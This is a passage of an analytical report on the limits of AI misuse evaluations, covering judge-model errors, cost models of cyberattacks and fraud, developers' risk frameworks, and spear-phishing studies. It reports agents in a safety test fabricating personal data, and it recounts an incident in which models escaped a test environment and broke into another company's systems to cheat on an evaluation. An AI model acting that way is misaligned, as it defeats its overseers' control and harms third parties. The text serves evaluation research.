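The stronger judge disagreed with the human annotators in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the weaker one in 23% to 41%. On 156 tasks, that is about 23 to 64 disputed verdicts. Both judges were usually too lenient. They classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. If an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, the annotators counted it as a failure, but a judge sometimes passed it. In one case, a judge noted that the agent had started the task but still classed the response as an outright refusal.

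Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. But in Mandarin Chinese both judges were stricter than the annotators, so a fixed penalty for leniency would have made the Chinese results less accurate. Translation could also break the simulated software tools the agents used, if a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool. Agents in English failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks, and similar problems appeared in other languages. A low score could therefore mean that an agent was unsafe, that it was incompetent or that the test was broken.

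The agents sometimes noticed that the setting was artificial. One produced false personal data for an identity application while saying that such simulations should be used responsibly. We don't know whether it would have done the same for a real customer. The organisers ran each combination of model and language once and rightly presented the exercise mainly as a study of method.

### When imperfect tests can still rank models

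One could accept all these faults and reply that evaluators seldom need to know exactly how dangerous a model is. They need to know which model is more dangerous and whether models are getting more dangerous, and they can learn both from a biased test if the bias is the same for every model.

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this view. The researchers tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological misuse and compared their AI judge with three human experts. The judge's rank correlation with the experts was 0.78 for how well a model resisted pressure to help and 0.63 for how usable its harmful answers were, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. But the judge also gave scores 23.8 and 18.4 points higher than the experts on a 100-point scale, so the researchers use it to rank models and not to measure absolute risk. Rankings would not be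 enough for a developer whose rules depend on a fixed threshold, because a 20-point error might put a model on the wrong side of it.

Ranking two models is reliable only when the true difference between them is larger than the difference between their measurement errors. An error that affects both models equally cancels out. The Naptime results in the table show how badly a ranking can go wrong, using scores on the buffer-overflow tasks with 20 attempts each.

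| Model | Original prompt | Naptime |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.02 | 0.99 |

With the original prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo looked as capable as GPT-4 Turbo and far more capable than Gemini 1.5 Pro. With proper tools, GPT-3.5 Turbo came last. The original test had hidden most of the two strongest models' ability but almost none of the weakest model's.

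Simulated victims can distort a ranking in the same way. When Moore and colleagues ranked six persuaders, a script that only repeated itself came second with one language-model target and first with another, ahead of every leading model. It came last with a target built to update its beliefs step by step. This last ranking is more believable, but the researchers did not test all six persuaders on people, and the step-by-step target was only slightly better than the ordinary ones at reproducing individual people's final beliefs.

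The direction of a trend is more reliable than a ranking of similar models. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released over 18 months and found that each generation beat the one before it on the same token budget. No plausible error in the test would turn that improvement into a decline. The measured speed of improvement depends on the budget, though, and despite the average improvement, AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. AISI now tests leading models at several budgets, so readers can see whether a score was still rising when the test stopped.

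## The view that capability scores miss what drives attacks

Even if evaluators fixed all these faults and could measure exactly how well a model deceives people, they wouldn't know how many attacks to expect, because the score leaves out attackers' costs and choices and the targets' defences. On this view, the main problem with evaluation is using scores to predict attacks.

Biology provides some of the best evidence. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work. The trial may have missed a small effect, and newer models might do better. Still, we would expect this contrast if a model greatly improved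 one step while other steps still stopped most people.

CSIS defines a "gate" as the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular attacker, and a "ladder" as the money, skill, equipment and access that the attacker already has. It calls the remaining gap between them the distance to harm. AI adds rungs to the ladder, but the same rung might bring a well-equipped laboratory up to the gate and leave a novice far below it. A scammer's ladder might include a list of phone numbers and bank accounts for receiving the money, and a model that writes well supplies neither. CSIS therefore wants evaluators to record which human steps and physical constraints remain. The framework covers only feasibility, though, and many feasible attacks never happen because attackers would gain too little from them.

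### Hazard, frequency and consequence

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, by Cisco researchers Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), makes the fullest argument for this view. It starts from the three parts of an ordinary risk assessment: hazard identification (what could go wrong), frequency analysis (how often it will happen) and consequence analysis (how much harm it will do). Benchmark designers identify a hazard when they choose what to test. They do part of the frequency analysis when they run the test, because attackers are more likely to use a model that works reliably. They leave out the rest of the frequency analysis and all of the consequence analysis.

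Lukošiūtė and Swanda name four things that lead attackers to adopt a tool: lower costs, the ability to attack many more targets at once, ease of use for people with little expertise, and help getting past defences. The consequences depend on who adopts the tool, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible, and whether it brings in people who couldn't attack before.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda use phishing as their example of a capability with little visible effect. Language models could write fluent phishing emails cheaply, and seemed attractive on all four counts. Yet the FBI recorded no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that counts attacks, saw a sudden fall after March 2023, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web domain names. If losing free domains reduced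 phishing that much, the difficulty of writing emails was probably not what limited it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make some emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most susceptible people reply. If so, a test that scores how convincing emails are would measure a skill that some scammers don't want.

These figures are weak evidence about AI because they don't separate out the attacks that used it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also acknowledge that slow adoption would look like no adoption at first. In 2026, however, Google reported that it had for the first time identified an attacker using a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI's help. A zero-day exploit attacks a software flaw that defenders don't yet know about. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks its discovery of the exploit may have prevented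 this. So attackers do adopt new capabilities, but how much harm follows depends partly on defenders.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also applied their method to chatbots that answer hackers' technical questions. They wrote 100 realistic, neutrally worded requests and put them to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now old models. The models complied with 90% to 99% of the requests and answered 33% to 55% correctly. They rated the risk as moderate, lower than those scores alone might suggest, because such help made a trained attacker somewhat faster without allowing many more attacks, and a complete novice still couldn't carry one out. The rating is a judgement, so another analyst could weigh the same factors and disagree.

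### What a success rate misses

As the earlier spear-phishing example showed, cheaper attempts can make a losing attack profitable. The smallest gain per successful attack that covers the attacker's costs is

break-even gain = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success

Suppose a gang sends fake invoices to companies. Each attempt costs $200 in research and correspondence, and 2% succeed. AI then cuts the cost to $20 without changing the success rate. A successful fraud would cost 1,000 of the companies at least $10,000 each, and another 40,000 between $1,000 and $10,000 each.

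| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 2% | 2% |
| Cost per attempt | $200 | $20 |
| Break-even gain | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Companies worth attacking | 1,000 | 41,000 |
| Expected frauds, at one attempt each | 20 | 820 |

A test of success rates gives the same result in both columns, although the number of victims has risen 41-fold. Most of that rise comes from the 40,000 smaller companies, and no test of the model could show how many such companies exist. Defences matter just as much. If the extra volume helped email providers recognise the fraud and the success rate fell to 0.2%, the break-even gain would return to $10,000. Only the original 1,000 companies would be worth attacking, and the gang would expect 2 successful frauds, fewer than before it had AI.

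Researchers can measure some of these quantities, as studies of the profits from voice phishing do. But a tenfold fall in the cost of a whole attack requires savings at almost every stage. If a stage accounts for a share *s* of the total cost and AI makes that stage ten times cheaper, the new total is

1 − 0.9 × *s*

of the old one. If writing the emails is 5% of the cost of a phishing campaign, the attacker still pays 95.5% of the original bill. That could explain why fluent models seemed to have so little effect on the number of phishing attacks. To know whether a new capability matters, evaluators need to know what each stage of an attack costs.

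### Google DeepMind's four stages

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that the main danger of AI in cyberattacks is a collapse in the cost of stages that used to take a lot of time, money or skill. They built an evaluation around those costs and propose tracking the cost of a basket of typical cyberattacks, much as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of typical goods.

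**Choosing the attack chains.** The researchers drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, records of past breaches from Google's security firm Mandiant, and a public database of major incidents. They favoured attacks that are common, severe and likely to benefit from AI, and settled on seven chains:

- phishing
- malware
- denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a service with traffic
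- interception of messages between two parties
- attacks on previously unknown software flaws
- SQL injection, which slips commands into a website's database
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in web pages

The misuse data they describe cover how known hacking groups from more than 20 countries used Gemini. Scammers who use another company's model, or run a model on their own computers, would not appear in such data.

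To find the costly stages of an attack, the researchers divide it into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final actions. Ten of Google's security experts estimated how many working days and how much money a typical Google expert without AI would need to repeat each phase of 13 major attacks, including the WannaCry ransomware outbreak and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. The researchers priced the labour at $500,000 a year and counted a phase as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total resources. Weaponisation, in which the attacker builds the malicious tool, was a bottleneck in nine attacks and averaged 36% of the cost. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven attacks and averaged 19%.

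On these averages, making reconnaissance ten times cheaper would lower the total cost by about 17%, doing the same for weaponisation would lower it by about 32%, and doing both would only halve it. But the researchers chose the 13 attacks for their exceptional impact, and none was an ordinary consumer scam, so the proportions may be quite different in social engineering. They name three bottlenecks for phishing (learning about the target, making the malicious attachment or link, and delivering it) but don't estimate their costs.

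**Testing the bottlenecks.** Each test should show how much easier AI makes a bottleneck stage of an attack. The proposed measures are how long the model takes compared with a person or existing tools, how reliably it succeeds, how much expertise its user still needs, and how well it repeats the task across many targets. Measuring repetition across targets would reveal the change that a success rate did not show in the fake-invoice example.

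Evaluators would then combine the measures into a "cost differential score" for each model. A higher score would mean that the model could reduce the cost of attacks more.

The published trial reported the share of challenges that the model solved instead of this score. Later that year, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) still used solved challenges as a proxy for the savings an attacker could expect. So the cost approach still has measurement problems. If weak elicitation hides what a model can do, it also hides how much money the model would save an attacker. Numerical risk models also estimate the frequency and damage of attacks, but they need the same inputs.

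### The trial and what followed

Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges, with a limit of 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11: both trivial challenges, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. It often mistyped commands or got stuck trying small variations on a generic plan. The researchers judged that it could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

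By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, two of them through unintended shortcuts that Google's experts considered minor. Some of the gain over the earlier result may have come from more generous testing, because Google DeepMind now allowed between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and let the model search the web. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of 13 new challenges that simulated complete attacks.

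In October 2026, Google could not rule out that the newer Gemini 4 Argon, without its safeguards, was approaching the company's critical level for cyberattacks, according to the safety report quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. OpenAI also could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its model Astra. Help Net Security reports in *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026) that Google's next model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 88.2% on a test of finding vulnerabilities in real software and 54.8% on a test of whether attackers could exploit them.

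Even a score of 88.2% is not enough to tell whether attacks will become more common. Google planned to give Carbon first to selected cyber defenders, who could use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. The same score would be more worrying if criminals got the model at the same time as defenders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, therefore advises developers to consider how much a model helps defenders as well as attackers.

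Tests can include some of what people who hold this view say they omit. In Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, models attack real phones, databases and networks that keep their normal defences, with no planted flaws and no hints about where to look. Success there is much better evidence about attacks on defended systems than solving a puzzle is, but it doesn't show whether an attacker would find the work worth paying for.

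### The neglected stages

Rodriguez and colleagues also found that existing evaluations concentrated on exploiting vulnerabilities and gave too little attention to reconnaissance, evasion (avoiding detection) and persistence (keeping access to a system after breaking in). An intruder who stays hidden for months can do far more damage than one defenders remove within an hour, so a model that helps with concealment could be dangerous even if it is poor at breaking in.

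The trial partly supports this view. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 40% of the challenges on operational security, which includes evading detection, but only about 6% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. An evaluator who tested only exploitation would have missed the area where the model did best. But the researchers suggest that the operational-security challenges may have been easier because they required fewer long sequences of error-free commands.

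For reconnaissance, the trial offers little support, because the model solved only 11% of those challenges. The rates are also rough because there were so few challenges, and a single success in nine gives 11%. Better evidence is that real attackers were already using AI to research their targets, and that the experts estimated a high cost for this phase.

The trial also didn't test whether a model can deceive a person. Phishing is the first attack chain on the researchers' list, but their three kinds of challenge involve exploiting flaws, evading detection and attacking simulated networks. Google DeepMind's harder set covers all seven chains, although the company gave few details when it introduced the set.

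### How anticipated attacks enter the basket

A framework built on past attacks could cover only the types of attack already seen. Rodriguez and colleagues want their basket to reflect "current and anticipated" methods, but their sources record past attacks and attempts. Choosing common attacks also makes new ones less likely to be included, because an attack that nobody has tried has a prevalence of zero. All seven chains in the basket are older than today's language models, and one of the examples of SQL injection is a data breach from 2008.

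The researchers looked ahead mainly by judging how AI would affect these past attacks. They gave priority to attacks that AI seemed likely to help with. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind also estimated how much of each phase of past attacks AI could foreseeably automate. Both steps can give early warning that a known attack is about to become easier to carry out, but neither would identify a type of attack that is missing from the records. The researchers plan to keep updating the basket, but a new type of attack may be added only after it has been used, just as statisticians add a new product to their basket after people have started buying it.

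One could object that this hardly matters if most of the harm will come from cheaper versions of familiar attacks, such as romance-baiting. Lukošiūtė and Swanda address a similar objection, that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become threatening, so evaluators should test broadly to get early warning. They accept that their framework has probably missed crucial factors, but argue that researchers can't test everything and need some way to set priorities.

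Evaluators do need to set priorities, but if they assessed the risk before building any evaluation, as this view recommends, they would never test a capability that attackers seemed unlikely to adopt. If they had misjudged the attackers, they might find out only after an attack. It would be safer to run cheap tests on many capabilities and use the analysis of costs and attackers to decide which ones deserve an expensive trial.

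A different limit is that the cost argument applies to people who misuse models, not to models that attack on their own. CSIS recounts a July 2026 incident, disclosed by OpenAI, in which models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The models followed an ordinary attack chain, exploiting an unknown flaw, gaining higher privileges and moving from system to system. But no criminal had compared the cost of the attack with the likely profit, so an analysis of attackers' incentives would have given no warning. Evaluators need other methods for such models.

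### Whose costs?

A cost estimate also has to specify the attacker, because a task that is cheap for an intelligence agency may be impossible for a teenager. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* surveys the safety policies of twelve developers and finds that many describe the attacker vaguely or not at all. Magic, an AI start-up, is unusually precise about the attacker in one cyber threat, a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million worth of computing. Other developers use labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them. The policies of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia do not describe an attacker for either cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction.

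The taxonomy describes an attacker by six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Infrastructure has four levels and each of the others has five, which gives 5⁵ × 4 = 12,500 possible profiles. Nobody could test them all, but evaluators can state which profile a test is meant to represent. If they don't, their choices about the test make the assumptions for them:

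- **Skill.** Testers who only write prompts are imitating a fairly unskilled attacker. An expert might retrain the model to remove its safeguards.
- **Budget.** A low cap on computing may suit a lone amateur but underestimate what a funded group could do.
- **Time.** A single short session leaves out attackers who can return for weeks. Mandiant found that intruders in 2025 had typically been inside a network for 14 days before anyone detected them.
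- **Infrastructure.** The software and equipment in the test environment imply that the attacker has them too.

The number of attempts evaluators choose to allow can greatly change the result. If a model has a 5% chance of completing an attack on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23% in five tries and 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99% in a hundred. A patient attacker with many possible targets might get a hundred tries, but an attacker who wants to enter one well-guarded network might get only one, because a failed attempt could alert the defenders. Readers need to know which kind of attacker the evaluators assumed to judge the risk from either percentage.

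Profiles can also describe people who have not yet attacked anyone, whereas standard catalogues of attack techniques record what past attackers did. Profiles therefore depend less on the historical record, but the taxonomy still bases its levels of money and time on past cases, such as the cost of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe. If AI makes attacks cheaper, a group at a low funding level may be able to do what once required a much higher one.

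The six attributes leave out motive. Two gangs with the same skills, money and equipment could have identical profiles, yet one might switch to AI-run romance scams while the other stays with ransomware because it already knows how to collect the payments. A profile can help evaluators estimate the resources each gang would need for an attack, but they would need evidence about the gangs' choices to predict which attack either will carry out.

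## Whether identified attack types are tested

Identifying a serious attack type does not guarantee that evaluators will test for it. Developers' safety frameworks make this easy to check, because they list the risks that each company promises to assess. Social engineering is a good example to look for because criminals already use AI for it, researchers have studied it for years, and OpenAI put it on its list and later removed it.

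### Persuasion at OpenAI

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023) tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; model autonomy; and persuasion. OpenAI put its tests of deception and social engineering under persuasion. Its main concern was that strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human effort, such as a one-to-one conversation, but a model could produce anything up to its own level of skill at almost no cost.

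OpenAI defined four levels of persuasive ability:

- **Low.** The model is about as persuasive as a low-quality article.
- **Medium.** It matches typical human writing, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. OpenAI thought that this would significantly help ordinary scammers and spear phishers, much like "hiring a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce".
- **High.** It matches a person who can change opinion across a whole country.
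- **Critical.** It can convince almost anyone to act against their own interests.

OpenAI had promised to measure a skill that scammers need, but it had national politics in mind when it set the level that would block a release. It allowed itself to release any model that it rated medium or lower with safeguards in place, so a model that greatly helped ordinary scammers could still pass.

OpenAI also called its list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns", meaning categories of catastrophic risk it had not yet recognised. Staff would follow new research, watch for misuse and keep reviewing whether to add a category.

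In April 2025, OpenAI replaced this version with a second one, which moved persuasion outside the framework and tracks three categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a comparison of developers published that November, lists the same three categories. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) applies the framework to the model Astra.

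### The five criteria

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The table applies these criteria to romance-baiting scams in which a model does the work of hundreds of chat operators. OpenAI has not published such an analysis, so the right-hand column is one possible reading.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | AI-run romance scams |
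|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal path leads from the capability to severe harm | Plausible as a crime, since people trusted a model more than human operators in a week-long experiment, but less clearly a path to severe harm |
| Measurable | Evaluators can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for severe harm | Doubtful, because simulated victims are unreliable and trials with people are slow |
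| Severe | A plausible threat model ends in severe harm | Doubtful, unless one adds up the losses from a great many gangs |
| Net new | Nobody could achieve the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that attacker using the tools of about 2021 | Possibly met, because scale and cost count |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can prevent it | Probably not met, because losses build up over months and banks can respond |

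OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Ordinary fraud falls far below this threshold. Americans reported losing $2.1 billion in 2025 to scams that began on social media, and that figure would have to rise about 95-fold to reach $200 billion. The real gap is smaller, because many victims never report their losses and the figure covers only one country and one channel. Even so, a company using this definition could understandably leave scams out.

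OpenAI tracks a risk only if it judges that the risk meets all five criteria, so one mistaken judgement is enough to exclude it. Suppose an attack type meets all five, and OpenAI's staff have a 90% chance of judging each criterion correctly. If their errors are independent, the chance that they track it is 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%. But a strict rule keeps the list short, which leaves more time to test each category thoroughly.

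OpenAI wrote that the framework covers risks that meet its definition of severe harm and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It did not explain which criteria they failed to meet, but the reference to severe harm suggests that severity mattered more than measurability. It also argued that many of the problems need solutions across society, such as standards for recording where content came from. It said it would restrict the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate misuse. This explanation covers political manipulation, influence operations and users' emotional well-being, but does not mention the scams and spear phishing that OpenAI had named in 2023.

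### What "measurable" leaves out

Whether an attack type can be measured depends on the available tests, not on how dangerous it is. If two attack types could do equal harm but evaluators had a good test for only one, OpenAI's criteria would let it track only that one. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) accordingly describes the tracked categories as established areas with mature evaluations. Under these criteria, an attack type that is hard to measure gets no test, when it might have had a poor one.

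There is a reasonable case for the rule. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches the "high" level in a tracked category until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If the test can't distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones, OpenAI will hold back some harmless models and release some dangerous ones in the belief that they are safe. The persuasion test in which a script that repeated itself outscored GPT-5 would have been a poor basis for such a decision.

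A company has less reason to pay for a good test of a risk it doesn't track, but the risk can't qualify for tracking without one. OpenAI partly addresses this problem with its "research categories", which include risks that need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously. It promises to develop threat models and better evaluations for them.

OpenAI's research categories include nuclear and radiological weapons but not persuasion. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, yet it kept the subject under research and noted how severe the harm could be. Being hard to measure was therefore not enough to remove a risk from the framework entirely. OpenAI must have had another reason for treating persuasion differently, and its own explanation suggests that the reason was severity.

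Social engineering still appears in one research category, "long-range autonomy", which means the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed". Phishing might also come up in cybersecurity tests, as one stage of an automated attack on a network. But a model that helps a gang talk a pensioner into a fake investment fits neither category, because people are directing it and nobody is breaking into a computer.

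### The dispute over the change

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected outside reactions to the change. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that helps people detect AI-manipulated content, called it a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive. He wondered whether OpenAI was simply pursuing revenue.

Courtney Radsch, a researcher on AI ethics, objected that OpenAI had ignored context. Persuasion might be gravely dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, or people living under authoritarian governments, even if most adults could resist it. This is an objection to the severity criterion, because a developer that counts only deaths, grave injuries and total economic damage can overlook the ruin of a fairly small group of vulnerable people.

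Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, was more worried about incentives. She thought it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their models came close to posing them. The critics had no direct evidence that this was OpenAI's motive, but the concern applies to any company that writes its own list of risk categories, because dropping a category takes less work than meeting its requirements.

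On the other side, an anonymous safety researcher outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that terms of service were a reasonable way to handle malicious persuasion. The researcher considered such persuasion difficult to evaluate before release, and less clearly defined and less clearly harmful than help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Persuasion also has good uses. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with chatbots could lead people to question conspiracy theories. A test of general persuasiveness would measure the same skill whether a model used it to correct false beliefs or to spread them.

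This argument is stronger against testing a broad category called "persuasion" than against testing for fraud. Evaluators could measure something narrower, such as whether a model can obtain money from a stranger while using a false identity. That ability would still be hard to measure, but it would be much more clearly harmful.

Unlike tests, monitoring after release shows what real attackers do. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams, fraud and influence operations. However, monitoring begins only once attackers have the model, and a company can monitor only its own services. It may also miss scams on those services, as the content filters missed the romance-baiting dialogues. A company that relies entirely on monitoring loses the chance to delay the release of a model that is unusually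 good at fraud.

### What other developers promise

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI's change, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation, which it now tests partly through experiments with people. Under version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026, a model reaches this level if, by interacting with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes situations, with additional harm at severe scale as a likely result. Google labels the level exploratory, describes the research as nascent, and warns that it may change the definition substantially.

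The two companies seem to agree on several facts. Google also thinks that manipulation tends to cause harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. Google cites these as reasons not to demand very costly security for the model's weights, whereas under OpenAI's fifth criterion, similar considerations help determine whether to track a risk at all. So a developer can accept that manipulation causes harm slowly and is partly preventable, and still commit to testing for it.

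Even so, Google's level may not cover much of social engineering. The definition does not mention fraud, and it describes a person whose beliefs and behaviour change while interacting with the model. It is unclear whether the definition includes a single tailored email that a model writes, or a script that a human caller reads aloud. Its coverage depends largely on which "high stakes contexts" Google identifies.

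Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and for automated research and development. It has none for persuasion, scams, fraud or cyberattacks. A missing threshold doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic overlooked the risk, because the company reserves this policy for the most severe harms, such as existential threats, and deals with other risks elsewhere.

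Fraud is one of those other risks. Anthropic (2026) says its red-teaming can include attempts to get a model to take part in fraud, but its scaling policy ties test results to a threshold for biological weapons and not for fraud. Anthropic's June 2026 legislative proposal had similar priorities. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the proposal's four catastrophic risks as biological weapons, the large-scale discovery of software vulnerabilities, loss of control, and AI that automates its own development. Anthropic disrupts scams on its own service, so it can't have left them off these lists out of ignorance.

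Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's frontier AI law and other regulations. Its December 2025 announcement of the framework listed cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control as risks. By July 2026, the company's summary of the framework also included harmful manipulation.

Meta and OpenAI both identified scams but made different decisions about them. Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework, which OpenAI credits as a partial source for the five criteria, listed widespread economic damage from large-scale, drawn-out fraud among the catastrophic outcomes in its cybersecurity section. Romance-baiting is an obvious example of such fraud.

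OpenAI has since listed harmful manipulation again, as one of four systemic risks in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to explain how it meets Californian and European rules. OpenAI illustrates the risk with influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion, but does not mention fraud.

OpenAI again lists manipulation as a risk but does not commit to testing for it. For cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, it estimates the probability and severity of harm and describes three tiers of capability, with examples of what a model could do at each. It describes no such tiers for manipulation, calls its approach exploratory, and argues that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than evaluations before release.

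### What governments ask for

Developers of general-purpose AI can follow the European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that they may choose another way to show this. But in August 2026, the European Commission gained powers to enforce the Act's rules that underlie the code.

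METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might apply the Code. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, based it mainly on the Code's safety and security chapter. Under this framework, the developer always assesses four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A few months earlier, some members of the European Parliament had complained that a draft of the Code made testing for disinformation voluntary.

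METR describes manipulation as distorting people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers" with persuasion, deception or personalised messages. A mass scam fits this description better than it fits OpenAI's examples, which are about public opinion. The same might be true of a fraudulent call to a company's finance director.

METR's example has two steps for risks beyond the four. The developer first lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, including risks to economic security. It draws on outside research, monitoring and incident reports, and information from regulators and AI research institutes.

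The developer then selects risks for closer assessment, considering whether they come from the model's advanced capabilities, whether they could have a large effect on society, how quickly the harm would occur, whether anyone could undo it, and whether it could cause further harm. Several of these considerations resemble OpenAI's criteria, but here the developer weighs them together and a slow harm isn't automatically excluded. In METR's example, the developer then defines tiers for each selected risk, including at least one beyond what its current models can do.

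The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has drafted voluntary guidance called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1). The second public draft, from January 2025, recommends that developers anticipate how people might misuse a model before measuring the risk, and that they collect information about misuse after release and respond to it. Under both the European and American approaches, developers should look beyond a fixed list, but they still decide most of what to add.

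Those decisions are easier to judge if developers publish their reasons. In the August 2025 version of METR's example, the developer states which risks it considered and why it included or excluded each one. Anthropic similarly promises to explain in its regular risk reports how it decides which catastrophic risks to assess. Without such explanations, outsiders can't tell whether a company overlooked an attack type, thought it too minor, or didn't know how to test it. A wider search would help with the first problem, evidence about harm with the second, and better experiments with the third.

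Published lists of attack types show that identifying an attack doesn't guarantee that it will be tested. OpenAI identified social engineering as important enough to track and kept it in its framework for 16 months before removing the category. A lower bar for severity might have changed that decision, but a longer list of attack types would not have. Readers can't use published lists to tell how many attack types everyone has overlooked, because they can notice a gap only if someone has already identified the missing attack.

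## Whether known phishing attacks can be measured

Phishing is a good test of whether people can measure a type of attack once they have identified it. Security researchers have studied it for about 20 years, nobody doubts that it does harm, and experimenters can simply count how many recipients click the link.

An attacker's income depends on more than clicks, though. For each email or call,

expected income = chance that the target complies × chance that compliance leads to money × amount taken

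Researchers can measure the first factor by sending people emails, but they can't measure the other two without stealing from participants. Most researchers who study phone calls can't measure even the first factor directly, so they play people a recording and ask what they would do. News reports often treat clicks, stated intentions and losses as the same outcome, although they are different.

### Emails to 101 volunteers

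In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, in exchange for a $5 gift card or donation. The volunteers gave their affiliation and field of work and expected to receive targeted marketing emails. They did not know that the emails would imitate phishing or that the researchers would track their clicks. The researchers randomly assigned the volunteers to four groups of about 25.

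| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic, adapted from real spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

The AI tool searched the web for each volunteer, mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and compiled a profile. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote an email based on the profile. The profiles were accurate and useful for 88% of volunteers. People corrected the text of about half the emails in the last group, usually by changing a few words, which helps explain why their work made so little difference.

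Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between the generic email and the others. The evidence that AI and human experts did equally well is much weaker. Fourteen clicks in a group of 26 are compatible with a true click rate from about 35% to 71%, so either the AI or the experts could have been better by more than 20 percentage points.

The experts' task also differed from the AI's. They wrote one email inviting their whole group to join interdisciplinary research projects, while the AI wrote a separate email for each person. The result is therefore little evidence of how well an expert would do after studying each target. When the researchers did the AI's job by hand for four people, it took them about 34 minutes per person, while the AI did it for roughly four cents.

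### Emails to a whole university

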